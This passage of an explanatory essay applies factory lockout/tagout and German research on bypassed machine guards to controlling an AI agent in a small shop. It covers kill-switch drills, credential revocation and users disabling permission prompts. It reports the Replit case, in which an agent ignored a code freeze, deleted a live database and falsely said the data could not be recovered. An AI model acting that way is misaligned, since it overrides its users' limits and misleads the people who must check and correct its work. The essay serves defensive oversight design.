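| Refunds and migration | Halted within 20 seconds, with records that match the test data |
| Scheduled job | Doesn't run, either when due or after the reset |
| After the reset | Nothing starts until the owner gives a new task |

A drill fails if any row fails. Averaging the rows would hide a failure, and a scheduled job that still runs after the stop can do as much harm as a slow response. The time in the first row minus the time in the second is how long the person took. If the owner needs four minutes to find a phone, faster software won't help, and the shop should slow down the mailing or send the alert to someone else as well.

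The bookkeeper should also practice using the stop button with only the written instructions, because the owner won't always be available. One drill should run on the live site at a quiet hour, with a harmless task, because the live switch may have an expired password even if the test switch works.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop is reliable. If the shop passes ten in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 passes in a row. The owner can't run 59 drills by hand, but a program can press the button on the test site every night and check every line except the first. The drills with a person can then be monthly.

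## Lockout/tagout and withdrawing an agent's access

The owner's kill switch has halted the agent partway through the address migration, and 18,000 orders need repair. The repair will take hours, during which a scheduled job or something using a forgotten credential could change the same orders again. Mechanics working inside a stopped press face a similar danger, because somebody may switch it back on. Factories prevent this with lockout/tagout, which keeps a machine cut off from its energy sources until everyone working on it has finished.

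### Locking out a press

Suppose two mechanics have to replace the brake lining on a part-revolution press. The US rule, as set out in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), has them work in roughly this order:

1. They tell the operators and anyone else who works around the press that they are about to lock it out.
2. They work out what kinds of energy the press holds, then shut it down in the normal way, because an abrupt stop could create a new hazard.
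3. They isolate every energy source by opening the main electrical switch and closing the valve on the compressed air line.
4. Each mechanic fits a personal lock that holds the switch and the valve in the "off" position and identifies its owner.
5. They deal with stored energy. They let the flywheel stop, release the trapped air and put a block under the raised ram.
6. They check the isolation, usually by trying to start the press. If anything moves, they have missed a source.
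7. They replace the brake lining.
8. They clear away their tools and check that nobody is in the way. Each mechanic then removes their own lock, and they tell the operators before anyone starts the press.

OSHA doesn't count ordinary controls such as push buttons and selector switches as isolation, since they only send a signal to the control circuit and leave the power connected. *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), OSHA's explanation of the rule, describes a worker who knocked a switch while dusting a control room. The door of an asphalt mixer closed, killing a colleague who was inside changing its paddles. Nobody had cut off the electricity to the switch or the air that moved the door.

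Another death shows why stored energy needs a separate step. Two men repairing a press brake shut off the power and, ten minutes later, fitted a metal bar to turn the flywheel by hand. The flywheel had not completely stopped, and the bar flew out of their control and killed a colleague watching from a ladder. If stored energy could build up again, the crew must keep checking for it until the work is done.

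Each worker uses a personal lock, so nobody has to rely on a colleague to remember that they are still working. If two mechanics are servicing a machine and one finishes early, the other's lock still keeps the switch off. A larger crew can put the keys to the machine's locks in a box, and each worker then puts a personal lock on the box. If a worker goes home and leaves a lock on, the employer may remove it only under a procedure prepared in advance. The employer has to confirm that the worker has left, make every reasonable effort to reach them, and make sure they know the lock is gone before they start work again.

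### When guards are not enough

During ordinary production, US factories rely on guards and safeguarding devices. The lockout rule applies when a worker has to remove or bypass one of these, or put any part of the body where the machine does its work. In OSHA's example, a table saw operator who adjusts the wood with the guard in place doesn't need lockout. If a piece jams against the blade and the operator has to move the guard to free it, the rule applies, even in the middle of a production run.

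Lockout/tagout has an exception for minor adjustments and tool changes that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, if the worker has other effective protection. Smithers (2014) notes in *Double protection* that OSHA's guidance accepts a guard with an interlock that shuts the machine down when somebody opens the guard.

The same distinction applies to an agent. Permission prompts and the checks inside each tool protect the shop during the agent's normal work, but they give little protection while somebody is changing those safeguards or the data they protect. If the owner removes the refund program's duplicate-charge check to rewrite it, a refund request that arrives in the meantime will go through without that check. The owner should lock the agent out before a job like that or before editing live orders by hand, but doesn't need to before rewording a product page.

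### Why a lock is stronger than a tag

A tag carries a message such as "Do Not Start" and hangs where the lock would go. OSHA requires its fastening to withstand a pull of 50 pounds, but anyone can still operate the switch without the key or bolt cutters that a locked switch would require. Employers who use tags must teach workers that a tag is only a warning and may create a false sense of security.

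Tags can work well in a disciplined factory. At the hearings on the rule, one company that used only tags reported that it had 130 lost-time accidents in 488 million hours of work between 1980 and 1988, and that only one was even marginally related to tagout. OSHA accepted that several chemical plants and electric utilities had used tags successfully, and attributed their success to detailed procedures, extensive training, regular reminders and, most of all, punishment for anyone who ignored a tag. Like Honeywell's record of hand feeding, these results came from the companies themselves and are weak evidence about the average workshop.

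Nobody had good data comparing locks with tags. A draft NIOSH study had looked at 339 accidents in Ohio, but OSHA found that it didn't establish whether tags were in use when people were hurt. After a union challenged the rule, a federal appeals court told OSHA to justify its preference for locks. OSHA answered in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993) that lock-based programs are less susceptible to human error and should therefore prevent more injuries. This reasoning from how the two devices work is sound, but its conclusion is still a prediction.

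A lock protects workers only if it cuts off all power to the machine. In a government survey of 833 workers injured in 1980 while cleaning, repairing or unjamming equipment, two had been hurt after a lockout. One lock was on the wrong power line, and in the other case somebody had spliced a second line into the wiring beyond the lock.

### What the regulator expected and reported

In the same survey, 78 percent of the injured workers had not switched the equipment off. Of 176 who had switched it off and described what happened next, 91 were hurt because somebody turned it back on by accident or without knowing about the work. OSHA used this survey and several studies of deaths to forecast that the rule would prevent 85 percent of the deaths and injuries from hazardous energy, including 122 deaths a year. The studies varied in quality, and OSHA acknowledged using professional judgement to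 interpret them.

Eleven years later, OSHA reviewed the results in a June 2000 notice. *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* credits the rule with reducing deaths from unexpected start-ups by 20 to 55 percent in the car and steel industries. This range combines an annual rate with a seven-year total. The car workers' union reported a fall of 20 percent a year from 1989 to 1997, which would amount to more than 80 percent over the whole period. The steelworkers' union reported a fall of 55 percent over seven years at ten companies, or about 11 percent a year.

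Neither figure is good evidence that the rule caused the fall. The car study covered only deaths after the rule, so it can't show whether deaths were already falling before it. The steel study gave lockout deaths as a proportion of all deaths, which also depends on how many people died in other ways. The numbers were also small enough that a few more or fewer deaths could change the trend considerably. The car workers' union had counted 72 lockout deaths among its members between 1973 and 1988, fewer than five a year.

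The review's third source at least had a comparison group, with 157 injured workers in Maine's wood products industry compared to 251 uninjured ones. The injured workers were three times less likely to work somewhere with a lockout program. But a sawmill that runs such a program may also be more careful in other ways, and OSHA described the result as an association.

### The 2007 study of machine deaths

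Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy*, tested the rule more rigorously by following death rates from 1980 to 2001, covering the ten years before it took effect and the twelve years after. They also followed two groups of deaths that the rule should not have affected: deaths in manufacturing that didn't involve machines, and machine deaths in construction, which the rule doesn't cover.

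| Deaths | Average change per year, 1980–1989 | Average change per year, 1990–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, manufacturing | +0.15% | −4.59% |
| Machines, construction | −1.08% | −4.53% |
| Other causes, manufacturing | −2.93% | −2.71% |

Machine deaths in construction, which didn't have the rule, fell almost as fast after 1990 as those in the first row. Something else was probably making machines safer in both industries, so the first row alone doesn't show that the rule worked.

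After adjusting for the general downward trend and for changes in the economy and the workforce, such as the share of young men, the researchers found that the rule was associated with 0.05 more deaths a year per 100,000 full-time production workers, or about seven extra deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.25, so the result is indistinguishable from no effect. It changed little when the researchers assumed that employers had started complying early, in 1988, or had taken until 1993.

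Death records don't show whether a machine was under repair, so the study had to use all machine deaths as a proxy for lockout deaths. Earlier research suggested that 43 to 76 percent of machine deaths resulted from a failure to control energy. The rest, such as deaths of operators caught in running machines during production, would dilute any measured benefit from the rule, and an increase in them could hide it.

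The researchers also calculated the study's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Manufacturing had averaged 175 machine deaths a year before the rule. Preventing 85 percent of lockout deaths would have meant 64 fewer deaths a year if they made up 43 percent of that total, or 113 fewer if they made up 76 percent. They put the power at 0.50 for the smaller effect and 0.80 for the larger, so even if OSHA's forecast had been right, the study might have had only an even chance of confirming it.

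The confidence interval supports a firmer conclusion than those power figures suggest. If 0.05 corresponds to seven deaths, the lower end of the interval corresponds to about 20 fewer deaths a year, so the rule could have saved up to that many lives a year in manufacturing without the study detecting it. A saving of 64 doesn't fit the results unless the statistical model is badly wrong.

The study tested the legal requirement to lock machines out, not the practice itself. Some employers already followed voluntary guidelines, which had existed since the early 1970s, so the law changed little for them. Others apparently ignored the law, since it was among the rules inspectors most often found employers breaking. Bulzacchelli and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that lockout itself is ineffective.

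### How the deaths happened

In a second study, *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (2008), Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues looked at what people had been doing when they died. They read OSHA's summaries of 592 incidents between 1984 and 1997, in which 624 people died.

| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempted lockout | 348 | 58.8% |
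| Probably nobody attempted lockout | 55 | 9.3% |
| Somebody attempted lockout but made a mistake | 31 | 5.2% |
| Energy controls were in use, but equipment failed | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

In one typical case, a worker was cleaning the inside of a mixer when a supervisor started it from a remote panel. The supervisor couldn't see the worker and assumed a small safety switch on the mixer would keep it from starting.

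The law seems to have changed this pattern very little. Lockout was definitely missing in 59.6 percent of the incidents before 1990 and 57.2 percent of those afterwards. The small difference fits the explanation that many employers did not comply. The study couldn't show whether such deaths had become rarer overall.

Bulzacchelli and colleagues take the small number of deaths after an attempted lockout as a sign that the procedure works when people use it properly. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people locked machines out, which nobody counted. Among the 441 incidents with a known or probable cause, 38 involved some attempt at energy control. If crews locked out half of all repair jobs, a job without lockout was more than ten times as likely to kill somebody, but if they locked out only one in ten, the risk was nearly the same with or without lockout. The researchers also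 found their cases by searching for the keyword "lockout", which investigators may have used more often when lockout was missing.

Lockout still makes sense mechanically, because a press's motor can't start while a lock holds the main switch open. Both studies most likely mean that lockout protects the people who do it, but that the law led too few others to adopt it. The remedies the researchers discuss include keeping locks close to the machines and designing equipment that is easy to lock out. A single command that withdraws the agent's access and tests the result would probably help the bicycle shop more than a longer written policy.

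### The code freeze of July 2025

An instruction in an agent's prompt works like a tag, because it forbids an action but leaves the agent able to take it. Revoking the agent's credential works like a lock. The system receiving the request then rejects it, whatever text the model generates.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. He could restrain the agent only with instructions, which work like tags rather than locks. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to stop all changes to the live system. According to SaaStr's account, he repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than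 1,190 companies.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The number of warnings and the details of the freeze come from Lemkin's account. As in the PocketOS case, the agent's explanation, that it had "panicked", is poor evidence of the cause.

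SaaStr reports that Lemkin had not realised that the preview and live versions of the app shared one database, which the agent could access directly. It also reports that Replit offered no way to enforce a true freeze. A freeze that can't be enforced is like a factory switch with nowhere to attach a lock. OSHA lets employers use tags on such switches but has required new and overhauled machines to accept locks since 1990.

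Tags are also weaker for an agent than for factory workers. The companies that used them successfully relied on training and punishment, and a user can't discipline a model in the middle of a task. Physical tags can come loose, and an agent can similarly lose an instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did with her instruction to wait for approval.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025). Anyone checking a system's state after an incident should therefore inspect the system directly instead of asking the agent.

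Replit then separated the development and live databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses the live one. Under this setup, the same mistaken command would have destroyed test data instead. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. To lock the code itself, the user would need to withdraw the agent's permission to write to it.

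### Isolating every source in the bicycle shop

The kill switch has withdrawn the agent's credentials, but it used a list that somebody wrote months ago. Before anyone starts repairing the 18,000 damaged orders, the owner needs to confirm that the list was complete and that the block will last until the repair is finished.

The owner first messages the bookkeeper and the mechanic to say that the agent is locked out and nobody should give it a new token. In factories, people sometimes start an idle machine without knowing that a colleague is inside. Similarly, an employee who notices that the agent has stopped responding might try to help by reconnecting it.

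Next, the owner checks the release program's records to confirm that the migration stopped cleanly after the 18th batch, then lists everything that could still change an order, pay a refund or contact a customer. Most of these are ordinary programs that may still be holding work the agent gave them.

| Source | Where the owner cuts it off | What may be stored | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's account for reading live orders | Database | Open connections | Read one order |
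| Agent's token for the refund program | Refund program | Requests waiting their turn | Request a refund for an invented order |
| Release program's database account | Database | The unfinished migration | Log in without changing anything |
| Refund program's payment credential | Payment company | Refunds accepted but not yet paid | Look up an old payment |
| Mail program's key | Mail company | Messages waiting to go out | Send a message to the owner |
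| Scheduler's account | Scheduler | Jobs that have not yet run | Schedule a job that writes one line to a log |

The owner has to revoke each credential at its issuer, the system that created it and can invalidate it. Deleting the token from the agent's files is not enough, since an old script or a backup may contain another copy. Deleting only that copy is like pressing the stop button on a press but leaving the main switch on.

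Cutting off the ordinary programs may disrupt people who have nothing to do with the agent. Here the disruption is small, since the site is already showing a page that takes no orders. On a normal day, the owner would want the agent's refunds and emails to use separate credentials from the rest of the shop, so that locking out the agent doesn't stop customers from resetting their passwords.

### Stored work and cached tokens

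An agent may keep its access for a while after an operator revokes its credential, much as a flywheel keeps turning after the motor is switched off. Many systems exchange a long-lasting credential for temporary access tokens, which programs keep in memory so that they don't have to log in for every request. Some systems accept a temporary token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that the original credential is still valid.

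If these tokens last an hour and the owner revokes the credential at 10:05, a token issued just before then could work until about 11:05. The owner can wait until then or, if the database supports it, have it reject the old tokens immediately. A better solution is to choose five-minute tokens when setting up the agent, because an hour's wait before a 20-minute repair would tempt people to start early. In the 1980 survey, 19 percent of the workers who explained why they had left a machine running thought that switching it off would take too long or slow production.

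The owner needs to decide what to do with each piece of work stored in queues and scheduled jobs. Draining a queue often means letting it run until it is empty, but if it contains 4,000 mistaken refunds, that would issue them all. The owner should move the waiting requests to a separate list that no program reads, then cancel or approve them after the repair. A queue may also refill, because many programs automatically retry failed requests, so the owner checks the queues again every half hour, as a press crew would recheck the line if air could leak back into it.

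### Testing that access fails

The owner now tries each old credential from where the agent normally runs. Mechanics stand clear of a press when they try the start button, in case the machine starts. For the same reason, each test in the table is a request that would do no harm if it succeeded, unlike a request to refund a real order.

If the mail company answers that the key is invalid, the lock works. But if there is no answer because the network is down, the test has shown nothing, and the key may work again once the connection returns.

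These tests would reveal a lock on the wrong line, such as a revoked token that turns out to belong to the test site, but not a second line, such as a token the owner never knew about, because nobody would think to try it. To look for one, the owner watches the live database's log for ten minutes. With the site closed and the programs cut off, the only entries should come from the people doing the repair. Any other entry points to a source missing from the table. The owner would still miss a token that nobody uses in those ten minutes, so the database should also reject changes from every account except the repairers' own.

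### Two people, two locks

The owner will repair the addresses while the bookkeeper checks the day's refunds against the payment company's records. Each of them places a block in their own name on the agent and its tools. A small program keeps the list of blocks and does not restore any access until the list is empty. Only the person who placed a block can lift it, and the agent has no permission to change the list.

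The owner finishes at 2:00 p.m. and removes the first block. The bookkeeper still has 60 refunds to check, so everything stays off. If they had shared a single switch, the owner might have turned the agent back on, and the refund program could have paid out a waiting request while the bookkeeper was still comparing the totals.

Suppose the bookkeeper goes home at five and forgets to lift the second block. The owner, who administers the shop's systems, could override it. Under the factory procedure, the owner would first confirm that the bookkeeper has left, then phone to ask whether the refunds are finished. If nobody answers, it is safer to leave the agent off overnight, since the shop can manage without it until morning. If the owner does override the block, the bookkeeper has to know before opening the accounts again.

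Sometimes workers have to turn the power back on partway through a repair. OSHA's procedure is to clear away the tools, move everyone out, remove the locks, run the test, then cut the power and lock the machine again before continuing. In the shop, the owner may want to try the corrected migration on 100 orders before running it on the rest. The bookkeeper saves her work and stops, and she and the owner both lift their blocks. The owner then gives the release program a credential that expires after ten minutes, while all other access stays revoked. After the trial, they put both blocks back and repeat the tests, because the trial may have created new connections or queued new work.

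When both have finished, the owner checks that no temporary accounts or half-finished scripts remain and that the refund program's checks are back in place. The owner issues new credentials that give the agent only the access its next tasks require, and keeps the old ones disabled so that any forgotten copy won't work. The owner then reviews the held requests one at a time, discards the rest of the faulty migration and tells the staff that the agent is about to start. Its first job is a single refund, which the owner watches from request to payment.

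## Keeping people from bypassing the safeguards

The bicycle shop's agent is running again, with narrower tools, a few required approvals and an automatic check on its other actions. These safeguards protect customers only while they stay on, and the person most likely to turn them off is someone at the shop trying to finish a job. Bypassing was also the leading recorded cause in the American reports of press injuries, but those reports don't explain why people did it. German accident insurers have looked into the reasons.

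### Two German surveys

The insurers inspect the workplaces they cover, but their accident statistics don't show whether anyone had bypassed a safeguard. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, used two questionnaires to fill this gap. The first was answered by 940 people connected with metalworking companies. About 65 percent were inspectors or safety professionals, and the rest were attending the insurers' training courses. On average, they estimated that about 37 percent of safeguards in those companies were bypassed. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, divide this into 14 percent bypassed permanently and 23 percent temporarily.

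For the second questionnaire, inspectors recorded details whenever they found a bypassed safeguard or an employee pointed one out. The 202 cases help explain why people bypass safeguards, but they can't show how often it happens, because they include only machines with bypassed safeguards.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* presents a survey of 839 people conducted between 2020 and 2022 by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation. DGUV recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, in trade journals and through social media, and just under 70 percent were safety professionals. Respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The bypass was temporary, for a particular job, on 17.2 percent of machines and permanent on 10 percent. A permanent bypass is especially dangerous because the next person at the machine may not know about it.

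The drop from 37 to 27.2 percent doesn't show that bypassing has become rarer, because the older figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the newer one is a share of machines in all industries. A DGUV press release wrongly gave the older figure as 37 percent of machines. In wood and metalworking, the newer estimate was 39.6 percent of machines. Bypassing could still have declined, because a machine with ten safeguards counts as bypassed even if only one of them is. Most respondents (57.3 percent) believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade, and 18.5 percent believed that it had increased. Both surveys collected estimates, and nobody checked a random sample of machines.

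### Tasks without a safe mode

Of the 839 respondents, 63.3 percent named clearing faults among the tasks in which people bypass safeguards most, 52.1 percent named setup and 51.1 percent named repair. All three tasks often require workers to watch the machine closely or move it in small, precise steps, which a closed guard can prevent.

Movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens, had the worst record. 45.4 percent of respondents said people bypassed them frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1 percent for fixed guards and 14.9 percent for devices such as light curtains and two-hand controls. DGUV attributes the last figure to these devices getting in the way less. That is plausible, since a light curtain doesn't block the view of the work. But the survey didn't adjust for how common each type of safeguard was, and people have few chances to bypass a light curtain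 in a factory with few of them.

In many of the 202 cases, the machine gave people no good alternative to bypassing the safeguard. DGUV's full German report describes 100 machines on which people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic production. Sixty of these had no safe way to do the manual work that production still required. Among 82 machines with a bypass for setup, testing and similar work, 63 had no safe way to do that work. The report's overview puts the share without a safe solution lower, at 30 to 40 percent, so the exact proportion is uncertain. More than half of the machines were fairly modern, dating from 1995 or later.

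The other machines did have a safe method, but people still bypassed their safeguards, often because the safeguard slowed the work or blocked the view. For example, some automatic lathes had a setup mode that turned the part too slowly for polishing, so operators polished parts in automatic mode with the safeguard bypassed. People will avoid a safe mode that isn't good enough for the job.

In 69 percent of cases, people who had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task also left it bypassed for automatic production, although they could have reversed 90 percent of the bypasses quickly. They may have done so partly because they saw little danger. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the added hazard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. The researchers suggest that operators become more convinced with each uneventful shift that the bypass is harmless.

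These findings explain the order of remedies in *Machine safety* (2012), an article in the German safety-standards newsletter KANBrief. Manufacturers should first remove the incentive to bypass a safeguard, then make bypassing harder, and finally have the machine's controls detect it. The 2006 researchers warned that if a machine can't do its work with the safeguards on, making bypassing harder only changes how people do it.

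Safety professionals don't quite share these priorities. When DGUV asked the 839 respondents what helps most, 72.4 percent chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part and controls that detect a bypass. Only 41.5 percent chose safeguards that are easier to use. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) has a practical reason to take ease of use seriously. As an engineer, he had at least twice reviewed machines whose protective devices made them unusable.

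### When managers look away

Of the respondents, 50.7 percent knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a bypassed safeguard, and 16.9 percent said there had been no such case. DGUV compared companies that tolerated bypassing in at least some circumstances with companies that did not.

| | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanent bypass | 10.9% | 5.7% |
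| Respondents reporting an accident caused by bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

The figures show that tolerance and accidents tend to occur together. DGUV takes this as a sign that managers have a huge influence on safety, which may be right, but the link could have other explanations. A respondent may know about the tolerance only because an accident investigation revealed that a manager had known all along. The survey asked whether an accident had ever happened in the respondent's company or in the companies they supervise, so a consultant who looks after fifty factories is more likely than a safety officer at one factory to have come across both an accident and a tolerant manager.

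Poorly designed machines could also explain both the managers' tolerance and the injuries. If a press can't be set up with its guard closed, the manager has to tolerate a bypass or stop production, and the bypass then injures people. Company size also complicates the comparison. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees were more likely than those from companies with over 250 to say that a manager had known about the bypassing (59.1 percent against 45 percent), and they estimated that a larger share of machines had bypassed safeguards (37.1 percent against 23.1 percent). A stronger study would have inspectors count bypasses before and after some companies changed their policy, and compare the counts with those from similar companies that didn't.

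More direct evidence shows that employers matter. In the 202 cases, about 60 percent of operators said their company tolerated bypassing, and 14 percent said somebody expected it of them. Manufacturers sometimes encouraged it too. In 19 cases, their own installation or maintenance staff had shown people that it was possible.

### Scoring the incentive

DGUV's research institute developed a method for finding these problems before anyone bypasses a safeguard, and ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks for guards, now includes it. DGUV's web application *MaSeM* applies the method. Someone who knows how the machine works lists its operating modes, its safeguards and every task people do inside the protected area. For each task, they rate what a worker would gain from a bypass, such as higher output or a better view. The application uses these ratings to calculate the incentive to bypass each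 safeguard. A manufacturer can do this while designing the machine, and an employer can do it later.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a longer version with 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, from poor visibility of the work to managers who ignore bypassing. A safety practitioner marks each incentive as having no effect (0), a slight effect (+) or a significant effect (++). A spreadsheet then assigns one of four levels.

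| Level | Has somebody bypassed the safeguard? | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | At least half are marked ++ |
| Significant | Yes | Fewer than half are marked ++ |
| Moderate | No | At least one |
| Low | No | None |

The researchers call these levels probabilities, but the top two apply only after somebody has bypassed the safeguard. The result is therefore more useful for deciding which machine to fix first than for predicting bypasses.

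Five practitioners at four companies tried the tool on 18 machines and 37 activities. They recorded 20 combinations of task and safeguard in which people were already bypassing the safeguard. Convenience was an incentive in 18 of these, and the lack of an operating mode for the task was an incentive in 17. That agrees with the German findings, although it rests on the judgement of five people, and one company didn't consider the tool appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing. The test also showed that a safeguard's score can depend on the task, so each task has to be assessed separately. The light curtain on one wrapping machine scored "high" during wrapping but only "moderate" during cleaning.

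People can disagree about how seriously to take a high score. Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* takes the strictest view, that a machine with a high incentive for bypassing is unsafe and nobody should operate it. Most factories would probably prefer to add the missing mode. In a typical special mode, the machine runs slowly, perhaps at a quarter of its normal speed, and moves only while the worker holds down a control. This lets the worker see the part without being exposed to the machine at full speed.

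A more permissive mode, called "process observation", lets people watch the machine with very limited safeguards. The 2006 study accepted it only where nothing else would work, because companies that had it often misused it. A special mode can therefore become an officially approved bypass unless something limits its use.

### Standing rules and disabled prompts

People who use coding agents also remove safeguards that slow them down. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. About 62 percent had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

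Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent allowed programs that can run whatever code the agent writes, which has much the same effect. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users, which would mean almost everyone with a rule had a very broad one, or only of users with rules, which would mean about half did.

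None of these numbers is directly comparable to the German 27.2 percent. An allow rule for running tests is a normal setting, closer to an opening in a guard than to a missing guard. The 62 percent includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once, and some sessions without prompts may have run in a sandbox where the agent could do little harm. The broad rules are the closest match to a permanent bypass, since they remain after the task that prompted them. Auto mode suspends them, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

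UpGuard (2026) found similar habits in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. In 22.2 percent, the agent could delete files without asking. Only 1.1 percent contained a deny rule, which blocks a kind of action outright. People who publish their settings may be less careful than others, and one person may have published several files. UpGuard also sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming results. A plausible cause it identifies is that Claude Code offers to add an allow rule when a user keeps approving similar actions, and the suggested rule can be broader than the user needs. The supplier can thus help users weaken a safeguard, as the German installers did when they showed operators how to get round a guard.

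Comparable usage counts for other agents are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed users of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor before running their survey. One interviewee sometimes turned off permissions right away, while others gave blanket approval but kept certain commands or credentials off limits. Of the survey respondents, 22.4 percent refused to give blanket permission at all. The researchers didn't report results by product, so the study can't show whether one design leads to more bypassing than another.

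Users may perceive risk the way factory workers do, though. Salerno and colleagues found that familiarity was the main reason people became less careful, and weeks of good behavior from an agent reassure its user just as a thousand uneventful strokes reassure a press operator. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. If users do judge agents this way, they will be most tempted to remove the safeguards from an agent that rarely fails, and the fewest safeguards will be in place when it does fail.

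### Finding the missing modes in the bicycle shop

The shop's owner can apply the German method without special software by listing the tasks people give the agent, the safeguards that hinder each task, and what someone would gain by removing those safeguards.

| Task | Obstacle | Gain from a bypass | Is there a safe way? | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests | None | None | Yes, the sandbox | 0 |
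| Connect a new delivery company | The sandbox blocks its address | Half an hour | Yes, the owner adds the address | + |
| Find a fault that occurs only on the live site | The agent can't read the live error log | Several hours | No | ++ |
| Fix a broken checkout while the owner is away | Only the owner can approve a release | A night's sales | No | ++ |

The last two rows are the shop's equivalent of clearing a jam. Suppose the checkout fails for a few customers but works on the test site, because the made-up customers there all have addresses in a standard format. The agent can't see the errors on the live site. Late at night, the easiest solution is to let it use the owner's account as a one-time exception.

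A debugging mode removes the temptation to bypass the safeguards when fixing a fault. One click gives the agent a copy of the live error log without names or addresses. The agent can also request a copy of a failing order. A small program replaces the customer's details in that copy with invented ones of the same form, so an accented street name becomes a different accented name. The agent can then reproduce the fault on the test site, but it can't change a live order, make a payment or email anyone.

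The lathes with the slow setup mode show why the new mode needs proper testing. The owner checks whether the agent could have found each of the last ten faults on the live site while in that mode. If it could have found only six, somebody will probably give the agent the owner's account to find the other four. For the broken checkout, the owner lets the bookkeeper restore the previous version of the site, which the owner has already approved, so that new code can wait until morning.

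### Grants that expire

Some jobs won't fit any mode. Claude Code's manual mode, as Anthropic describes it, lets the user approve an action once or allow it from then on. If the agent needs the same unusual command twenty times in an afternoon, approving it each time is tedious, but allowing it from then on leaves the permission in place far too long.

The shop can offer a temporary grant for this. It names the requester, the task, the system and the permitted actions, and it expires after two hours. The system that issued the credential enforces the deadline, so nobody has to remember to restore the safeguard. This addresses the 69 percent of German bypasses that people left in place. Anyone who needs longer has to request a new grant, because automatic renewal would turn the grant back into a standing rule.

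Temporary access can also expire halfway through a job, so the program doing the work should check that enough time remains to finish each batch before starting it. If grants often expire too early, the owner should lengthen them, because people who keep losing access mid-task will look for a way to keep it permanently.

### Limits that users can't lift

Tired users will eventually switch off any safeguard they can, so companies can put the most important limits in settings that only an administrator controls. Anthropic lets Claude Code administrators choose the mode in which sessions start and add to the actions that auto mode never approves. Ordinary deny rules also help because, according to Anthropic, Claude Code checks them before any allow rule.

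In the bicycle shop, the owner is both the administrator and the person most likely to be debugging at midnight. The German figures suggest that small companies are especially prone to this arrangement. The owner could give the administrator password to the bookkeeper, or delay any loosening of the limits until the next morning. The delay would do little harm, because a temporary grant covers urgent cases, and by morning the owner may no longer want the change.

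Strict limits without a workable debugging mode would probably make things worse. An employee who can't get the job done with the shop's agent might paste customer records into a personal one, where the shop has no safeguards and no log. The shop should therefore set up the debugging mode before it imposes strict limits.

### Counting bypasses

The shop's logs can record every session with prompts off, new allow rule, temporary grant and use of a person's own account by the agent, and they should include the reason for each. Suppose the agent runs 60 sessions in a month and nine involve a bypass. If six of the nine were attempts to find faults on the live site, the owner knows that the agent needs a debugging mode. If the owner adds one and the next month has three bypasses in 70 sessions, the mode may have helped, but the numbers are so small that the reasons are more informative than the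 rate.

The owner should also count how often people use the debugging mode. If they use it in 40 of 60 sessions, it has become the normal way to work, as the "process observation" mode did in some factories, and the owner should find out why ordinary sessions aren't enough.

How the owner reacts will affect whether the count stays accurate. In the 202 German cases, 30 percent of operators sometimes concealed a fault and cleared it themselves. The researchers recommended logging such interventions to check the machine against its specification, and said the purpose should not be to burden the worker. They also noted that when a bypass is convenient, the people who buy the machine don't hear about the problem, so nobody complains to the manufacturer.

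An owner who records bypasses and never responds is tolerating them. For a first bypass, the shop could ask for only a sentence of explanation, then fix the obstacle within a week. If someone keeps bypassing a safeguard after a good alternative exists, the owner has to treat it as misconduct, even if that person is the owner.

### Remedy or concession

Showing users fewer prompts can look like giving in. If half of all users write rules to avoid the prompts, a company that removes them has officially allowed the bypass. Nobody would accept taking the guards off a factory press just because operators kept removing them.

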